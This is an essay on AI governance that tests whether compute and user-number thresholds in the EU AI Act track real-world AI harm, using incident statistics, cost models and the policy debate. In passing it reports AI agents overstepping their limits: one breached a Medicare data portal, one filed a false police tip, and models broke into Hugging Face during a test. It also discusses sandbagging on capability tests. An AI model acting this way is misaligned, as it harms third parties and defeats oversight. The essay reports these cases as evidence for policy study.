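Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. That number means little without the number of tasks the agents performed, because 19 cases would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but might be a good record in 100 million. Comparing OpenAI with a company that publishes nothing would also make OpenAI look more dangerous simply because it disclosed its incidents. Some incidents take months to become public. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

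In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in October. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in a report on its evaluations and internal use. The model's access to the live internet mattered more than its size, and Anthropic has since suspended that access for its internal evaluations.

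Smaller models may cause more accidents of this kind. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested AI agents and found that the smallest model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks, while the four most capable did damage on one each. The models also differed in their training, so size may not explain the difference. But if more capable models cause fewer accidents and are better at hacking, a total that combines accidents and hacking incidents could show no relationship with compute even though compute affects both.

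Help Net Security reported that the Commission began investigating X in January 2026 after sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool, possibly including child sexual abuse material, appeared on the platform. The OECD monitor also lists a lawsuit in which New Mexico alleges that the companies behind Grok ignored repeated warnings and failed to add safeguards.

Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is very high, but it does not show how much training the image tool needed. Many other AI tools can make such images, so frontier-scale training was probably not essential. Reach mattered more, because X gave the tool a large audience and let its images spread. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate such material, regardless of their size.

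### Counts and rates

Suppose that two chatbots have the following records over one year. The figures are invented.

| | Popular chatbot | Niche chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 5 million |
| Serious incidents | 50 | 5 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.1 | 1 |

The popular chatbot has ten times as many incidents as the niche one, but a tenth as many per user. If the popular one took 10^26 FLOP to train and the niche one 10^24, an analyst would conclude that more compute goes with more harm if they compared incident counts, but with less harm if they compared incidents per user.

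Incident counts and incident rates can both be useful. Halving the popular chatbot's incidents would prevent 25 a year, while eliminating the niche chatbot's would prevent only five, so a regulator with few staff might reasonably start with the popular one. But if the niche chatbot grew to 500 million users at the same rate, it would cause 500 incidents a year. Counts are more relevant to a user threshold, which is about total impact, while rates are more relevant to a compute threshold, which is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are themselves more dangerous.

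Uneven reporting could distort both comparisons. If journalists notice half of the popular chatbot's incidents but only one in 20 of the niche chatbot's, each actually had 100 incidents, and the niche chatbot's rate is 100 times higher.

### Why the test is hard

Serious incidents are rare, so two groups of models can have different counts by chance. Suppose two groups are used equally, and one has 10 serious incidents and the other has 5. If the groups were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. With 100 incidents against 50, it would occur less than once in 10,000 times. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for self-driving cars, where comparing severe crashes reliably takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

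The record may contain no catastrophes. If 20 models below the compute threshold ran for a year without causing one, the risk could still be as high as 14% per model per year, at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator could not treat that record as evidence that models below the threshold are safe.

Incident databases also cover some kinds of harm and some companies better than others. Allmendinger and colleagues write that databases based on media coverage overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. Companies' own reports do little to fill the gap: companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents that they could compare with securities filings. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture a shocking answer from a famous chatbot much more readily than a credit-scoring model that quietly disadvantages people in a non-English-speaking country. This bias probably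 makes both thresholds look like better predictors of risk than they are, since famous chatbots tend to have many users and large training budgets.

The choice of sources can change basic results. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records about AI agents. In 336 of them a generative AI agent had acted, and 24% of those involved real harm rather than a demonstration of what could go wrong. When they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. They warn that the registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates because it does not record how many agents people were using.

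Even with complete reports, an analyst would lack reliable compute figures for many of the models that matter most, including OpenAI's latest.

Models trained with more compute also tend to have more users, because the companies that can afford the largest training runs often own the most popular products. A link between compute and harm may therefore be a link between use and harm. If the correlation between models' compute and their number of users were 0.9 (on logarithmic scales), a study would need about five times as many models to separate the two effects as it would if compute and user numbers were uncorrelated.

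The most informative models are unusual ones, such as a very large model with few users or a small model with many. Claude Mythos Preview, which has restricted access, is probably a very large model with few users, though Anthropic has not disclosed its training compute.

Adjusting incident counts for use is not always right. Extra compute can make a model more capable, which attracts more users and leads to more incidents. In that case compute helps predict total harm, even if each conversation is no more dangerous. Studies should therefore report both incident counts and rates per use.

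### A study that could validate a threshold

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Researchers could ask, for example, how many serious incidents occur per million hours of use each year among people in the EU who use a given general-purpose model.

Researchers could measure outcomes using the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, adding near misses and attacks that safeguards stopped. Otherwise, a dangerous model with good safeguards would look harmless. Reviewers should grade each incident's severity without knowing the model's compute or popularity. They would also need a rule for how to count one fault that harms many people, a problem Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. Hacking, accidental damage by AI agents and psychological harm need separate analyses,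 since compute may affect them differently.

The exposure measure should reflect how much people use a model, not just how many people use it. Hours of conversation would suit chatbots, and completed tasks would suit agents. Researchers should record the number of users too, because the user threshold depends on it.

The comparison group has to include models below both thresholds that are subject to the same reporting duties as those above. Researchers should match models by release date, type of access and safeguards as far as possible, and include small models with many users and large models with few. They could check a random sample of each provider's logs, with privacy protection, to estimate how many incidents went unreported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests also correcting for the delay between an incident and its report, and for public attention,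 which it measures with Google search data.

A simple formula could then separate the effects of users and compute:

expected incidents = k × users^b × compute^c

Here k is a constant, and b and c measure how strongly incidents rise with users and with compute. If b is 1, ten times the users means ten times the incidents, so the risk per user stays the same. If b is 1.3, ten times the users means about 20 times the incidents, so the risk per user is higher on larger services. If c is 0.3, ten times the compute doubles the number of incidents among the same number of users. If c is 0, compute makes no difference.

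Some results would clearly count against each threshold:

- Compute would fail as a predictor of a model's danger if c were close to zero and the study were large enough to rule out a meaningful effect.
- The 10^25 FLOP line would fail if most serious incidents came from models below it. If the same happened at every cut-off that flagged a manageable number of models, the problem would be compute itself.
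- User numbers would fail if b were close to zero, or if the risk per user varied so much between models that ranking them by popularity said little about which caused the most harm.

If b were 1, the study would support counting users but would not justify any particular threshold, such as 45 million. Researchers should publish their thresholds in advance and test them on incidents from a later year, to avoid choosing ones that merely fit past data. They should report sensitivity and specificity at each threshold.

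Such a study is feasible for common harms. If two groups of models had equal use and one had twice the incident rate of the other, researchers would need about 70 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the lower rate were one incident per million users a year, each group would need about 23 million users for a year. Researchers would need more data in practice, because models within a group differ and a few popular ones could dominate the result.

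The Commission is better placed than outside researchers to collect the data, because it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. But its AI safety team has only 38 people, according to Soares, and the Commission would need reports from many providers that currently have no duty to submit them. Even with those reports, the study could not validate a threshold for mass-casualty attacks, because such attacks are too rare.

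## Whether a threshold can be justified without predicting risk

Regulators have to decide which models to examine before anyone can run a validation study of this kind. Defenders of compute thresholds say regulators need only an easy-to-apply first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that such a filter can be useful even if most of the models it flags are harmless. Critics reply that compute thresholds pick out the wrong models.

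### The case against compute thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly.

Hooker's first premise is that compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they use parameters, and a small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one. But later comparisons based on compute also support the premise. For example, DeepSeek-R1 outscored GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the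 estimated training compute.

A second premise is that training compute leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous or safe. Users can give a model search tools or long documents, or have it write many answers and pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques like these can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Safety training can make a model less dangerous, but two models with the same compute fall on the same side of a threshold even if only one has had that training.

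Hooker also argues that thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP have no scientific justification, because nobody can predict how much compute it takes for a particular dangerous ability to appear. For example, President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, but in Hooker's view such models do not pose clearly different risks from earlier ones. That would make xTrimoPGLM a false positive, though Hooker reports no tests of whether it has dangerous abilities.

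The last premise is less convincing. It is that fixed thresholds suit only stable, predictable quantities, such as birth weights, which roughly follow a bell curve. Speed limits and blood-alcohol limits, which Hooker also counts as successes, work because speed and alcohol have a stable link to crashes, however drivers' speeds are distributed. The better objection is that the link between compute and ability keeps shifting, and the evidence for that is strong.

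Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and some of the small models praised in the essay, including Aya 23, are Cohere's. The lab's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), summarizes the essay and adds three likely consequences. Developers may game the threshold, regulators may scrutinize the wrong models, and safety staff may neglect present harms such as bias and misinformation. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it could lead the company to support thresholds as well as oppose them, since a compute threshold spares firms whose models fall below it and burdens larger rivals.

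### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and agree that it may become a worse one. But they think Hooker's essay overlooks the role a threshold should play. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. A developer might have to take some precautions from the start, such as better security, but could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

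They think compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them. They estimated that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million.

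Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the same distinction. They call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and say it should not determine whether a company may take a high-stakes step such as releasing a model. They would base that decision mainly on capability thresholds, and perhaps one day on direct limits on risk. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for such a limit.

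The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and recommends regularly reviewing whether it achieves its purpose. The agreement among these works is partly due to shared authorship, since Koessler co-wrote two of them and Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre.

The two sides disagree most about what uncertainty implies. Hooker takes our inability to predict dangerous abilities as a reason to distrust any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler take it as a reason for precaution, because regulators need to examine models that might be dangerous before anyone knows whether they are. Uncertainty is a good reason to examine models, but it justifies selecting them by compute only if new dangers are more likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

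*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece on the AI news site Transformer, argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. It suggests setting a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount then expected for GPT-5. Heim and Koessler similarly thought that post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

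Later models fit neither prediction well. GPT-5 apparently took the lead with less compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training lifted DeepSeek-R1 past GPT-4.5, although efficient pre-training had already brought its base model close.

The evidence on hacking is more favourable. The first models to beat AISI's hardest tests were leading models that very probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold has therefore probably covered the first models with the most worrying ability measured so far, though it covers later ones less reliably.

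### Whether the EU uses its threshold as a filter

Heim and Koessler judged the AI Act mostly consistent with their approach. They thought compute could justify duties such as notification, testing and incident reporting, but were less comfortable with the duties to reduce risk and maintain cybersecurity. They hoped the Code of Practice would match those last two to test results.

They also relied on providers' right to rebut the presumption, which they read as exempting any model that turns out not to pose systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines narrow this exemption. A very capable model that is safe only because of its safeguards stays in the stricter class, so for that model compute does more than start an inquiry.

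The filter defence is also really an argument that a lower standard than the one in Recital 111 is good enough.

### How views have changed

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They considered it impractical to include later stages and saw no empirical basis for doing so. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly updates a released model's parameters, unless a clear rule excludes it. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. The 2025 study reported that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities had already weakened, and recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26.

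This is a change in how to count compute and where to set the threshold. Erben and colleagues still call compute the best available proxy before deployment, though they note that they do not necessarily agree with every claim in the study.

They also say that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and greatly improved them through post-training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. There are some signs now, such as GLM-5.3, whose developer attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. But frontier developers are also still increasing their training compute, so the condition is only partly met.

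### What a filter costs

We can test the filter defence on the earlier example of 100 models. Ten of the models are dangerous, and the threshold flags 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Suppose that a review prevents all the harm a model would have done, and count each review as a loss of 1 unit and each unreviewed dangerous model as a loss of L units.

| Policy | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
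|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 10 | 10L |
| Review 20 models at random | 20 | 8 on average | 20 + 8L |
| Review the 20 flagged models | 20 | 2 | 20 + 2L |
| Review everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The filter costs less than reviewing everything if L is below 40 (20 + 2L < 100), and less than reviewing nothing if L is above 2.5. Between those values, it is the best policy in the table. If L is 10, for example, the filter costs 40 units, while reviewing nothing and reviewing everything each cost 100.

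If L is 1,000, the total loss is 2,020 units with the filter and still 100 with a review of every model. The greater the feared harm, the greater the loss from each miss, and the stronger the case for reviewing every model if that is possible. This is a problem for defenders of compute thresholds, who often justify them by pointing to catastrophic harm.

The break-even value of 40 comes from the 80 models below the threshold, of which 2, or 1 in 40, are dangerous. Reviewing one of the 80 costs 1 unit and prevents L/40 units of harm on average. If only 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter would be cheaper until L reached 10,000. If each review cost €1 million, that would be €10 billion of harm, which a severe pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure could well exceed.

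The case for using a threshold as a filter therefore depends on how safe the unflagged models are. Heim and Koessler say that a compute threshold screens out models that are "highly unlikely" to pose large-scale risks. That is a prediction about risk, and few people test it because the required reviews cover only models above the threshold. A filter can be worthwhile despite many false positives, but it is hard to justify if nobody knows how many dangerous models it misses.

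A filter that predicts nothing also cannot be the best policy here. Reviewing 20 models at random costs more than reviewing none if L is below 10, and more than reviewing all of them if L is above 10. If L is exactly 10, all three policies cost the same.

Two of the assumptions favour reviewing everything. If a review prevented only half of a dangerous model's harm, the break-even value would double to 80. Reviews may also cost society more than the testing itself. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be a "death knell for many startups". If each review below the threshold cost 5 units, including the loss of products that small firms abandoned, the break-even value would be 200. Neither change justifies the filter if the feared harm is thousands of times the cost of a review.

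### When regulators cannot review everything

If regulators can review only 20 models, they can no longer choose to review them all. Reviewing the 20 flagged models costs 20 + 2L, while reviewing 20 at random costs 20 + 8L, so the filter is better for any positive L. A compute threshold can therefore be worth using even if it is a mediocre predictor, as long as no other way of choosing 20 models would catch more dangerous ones.

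A large L still affects how many reviewers a government should hire. With L at 1,000, one more review of an unflagged model would prevent 25 units of harm on average and cost 1. Limited capacity justifies using a filter this year, but not keeping capacity so low.

Reviewing every model may be manageable, depending on which models count. According to Pistillo and colleagues, just over 200 models had used at least 10^23 FLOP when they wrote, the level that the EU now treats as an indication that a model is general-purpose. That is fewer than the thousands of evaluations imagined in Transformer. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP was hard to forecast. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the top of that range, the Commission's small AI safety team would need a second filter to choose among the models above the threshold.

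The AI Act also makes providers responsible for evaluating their models. A shortage of officials limits how many results the Commission can check, but the Act could still require providers below the threshold to run a few cheap tests and report the results.

A regulator who reviews only flagged models can discover false positives but not false negatives. Erben and colleagues suggest raising the threshold if reviews keep finding little risk in the models it captures, and Transformer suggests something similar. Neither proposal has an equally direct signal for lowering it. Unless incidents or separate tests reveal dangerous models below the threshold, regulators who follow either proposal will tend to raise it even if such models exist.

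Random checks could correct this, but they take many reviews when dangerous models are rare. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two missed models in the example, officials would have to review 62 of the 80 unflagged ones. Moving a review from a flagged model to an unflagged one also lowers that review's chance of finding a dangerous model from 40% to 2.5%. So a regulator with few reviewers must choose between catching dangerous models now and learning whether its filter works.

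### Other triggers

If compute is a poor predictor, a regulator might prefer another trigger. The table compares the main candidates by when a regulator can apply them and how closely they track risk. The ratings in the third column are judgments by Heim and Koessler, who call their ranking a first pass. The ratings do not cover spending or revenue.

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | Link to risk |
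|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Medium |
| Capability tests | After training, before release | Medium to high |
| Number of users | Usually after release | High for some risks, low for others |
| Direct risk estimates | Before training, but very unreliable | High |
| Spending on a model | Before training | Not rated |
| Developer's revenue | Before training | Not rated |

Capability tests are the strongest candidate to replace compute as evidence of risk. They measure something closer to harm, and Pimpale and colleagues found that general ability scores predicted results on other benchmarks better than compute did. That finding supports using the tests to predict ability, but nobody has shown how well they predict harm.

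Capability tests are also harder to use as a legal trigger. Pistillo and colleagues point out that results can change with small differences in the prompt, that test questions may have leaked into the training data, and that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. Two competent evaluators could therefore classify the same model differently. There is also nothing to test before training, which is a problem if a dangerous model could be stolen or could do damage during development, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

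A threshold based on developer spending is close to a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing cost exceeded $100 million. The cost condition would have exempted smaller developers as computing became cheaper. But a change in chip prices alone could move a model across the $100 million line. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run would cost $70 million, assuming an advanced chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At $3.60 an hour, the same run would cost $140 million.

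A fixed spending threshold also goes out of date faster than a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which is growth of about 39% a year. If better training methods also make each operation three times as productive every year (the low end of the earlier range), a fixed budget buys the equivalent of more than four times as much compute each year. Models just below a spending threshold would therefore become more capable even faster than those just below a compute threshold.

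A revenue threshold is a sensible way to exempt small businesses from paperwork, because revenue indicates which companies can afford a review. But it is a poor way to identify dangerous models. A new, well-funded company with no sales could train a frontier model, while a profitable software firm might release only small, harmless ones.

A threshold based on users usually applies too late to prevent early harm. Heim and Koessler expect user numbers to track the risk of accidents well and the risk of misuse to some extent, but not the risk that a model pursues its own goals or that someone steals it before release. They suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models too.

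### Combining criteria

Mixed criteria can be better or worse than compute alone, depending on whether a model has to meet one criterion or all of them. Suppose a second test costs nothing, flags 20 of the 100 models and, like compute, catches 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Suppose also that its errors are unrelated to those of the compute threshold.

| Rule | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
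|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 2 | 20 + 2L |
| Compute or the second test | 32 | 0.4 on average | 32 + 0.4L |
| Compute and the second test | 8 | 3.6 on average | 8 + 3.6L |

The "or" rule has a lower total loss than compute alone if L is above 7.5, and the "and" rule has a lower total loss if L is below 7.5. The "or" rule also has a lower total loss than reviewing everything until L reaches 170, compared with 40 for compute alone. For severe harms, then, a regulator should prefer a rule that lets a model enter the stricter class by meeting any one of several criteria. The EU does this, at least on paper, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25. The final version of SB 1047 did the opposite by requiring both high compute and high cost.

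Combining two criteria helps only if they misclassify different models. Adding a spending threshold to a compute threshold does little, since both miss a cheaply trained model with a dangerous ability. A direct test of hacking ability would add more. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It calls this "a bit of a fudge" but says a fast-moving industry may need one. The drawback is that a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law applied.

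Hooker instead proposes an index that combines several measures and would single out the top 5–10% of each year's models for extra scrutiny. The cutoff would move as models change, just as the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income, moves when incomes do. The index could include tests for particular risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a regulator could rank similar kinds of models separately.

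A threshold that covers the top 5% of models on an index of several measures would not become outdated, and some current models would always receive scrutiny. Those models might not be dangerous, because there is a top 5% even in a year when every model is safe. Someone would also have to choose the measures and their weights, and the index would need validation as much as compute does. Hooker would keep compute as one measure in the index, while Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, would add other measures to compute. They disagree mainly about whether compute alone is good enough for the first step.

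### How developers may adapt

A threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heim and Koessler answer that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable and therefore less risky model.

Their answer works for models far above the threshold but not for those near it. Cutting a training run from just above 10^25 FLOP to just below it hardly changes the error that the scaling law predicts, so a developer could avoid years of extra duties with a loss of performance that few users would notice. A developer who wants the ability that 10^26 FLOP provides can't avoid those duties so easily.

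Erben and colleagues warn that any detailed definition of training compute may encourage designs that follow its wording but defeat its purpose. They consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The training compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP, but they recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute. They saw no evidence that anyone was doing so and would reconsider the rule if someone did.

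Narrow definitions can also create loopholes. The lower threshold in the revoked executive order applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Cohere suggests that a developer could have avoided this threshold by keeping the share of biological data low, even if the model remained just as good at biology.

Other triggers are no more secure. If the threshold were a test score, a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test measures, a practice called sandbagging. A spending threshold would invite disputes over what a company's own chips cost to use. Hooker's index could change if developers published many weak models. If developers release 1,000 models a year, the top 5% is 50 models. Another 1,000 small variants would raise that to 100, and reviewers would have less time for each. If the threshold depended on the largest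 known training run, a leading company could influence it by choosing when to disclose its own run.

These are predictions about how developers will behave, and none of these works documents a developer gaming a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is only 3% below the EU line, but one model is weak evidence, especially when the estimate is uncertain by more than 3%. A better test would be whether unusually many models fall just under the line and unusually few just above it. Outsiders' estimates are too rough for this when developers disclose little, but the Commission could run the test if it obtained training records for models on both sides of the line.

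Underreported compute would be hard to tell apart from more efficient training. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better methods. Mertens and colleagues found that efficient models needed about a fortieth of the compute of inefficient ones, so there would be many such developers.

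A threshold validated on past models may also work less well once it has legal effect, because developers can adapt to it. Suppose that the developers of three dangerous and three harmless models in the example move them below the threshold without changing their abilities. The threshold now flags 14 models and misses 5 dangerous ones, so filtering costs 14 + 5L, and reviewing everything becomes cheaper once L exceeds about 17 instead of 40. Regulators would have to repeat any validation after the law took effect and include models just below the threshold.
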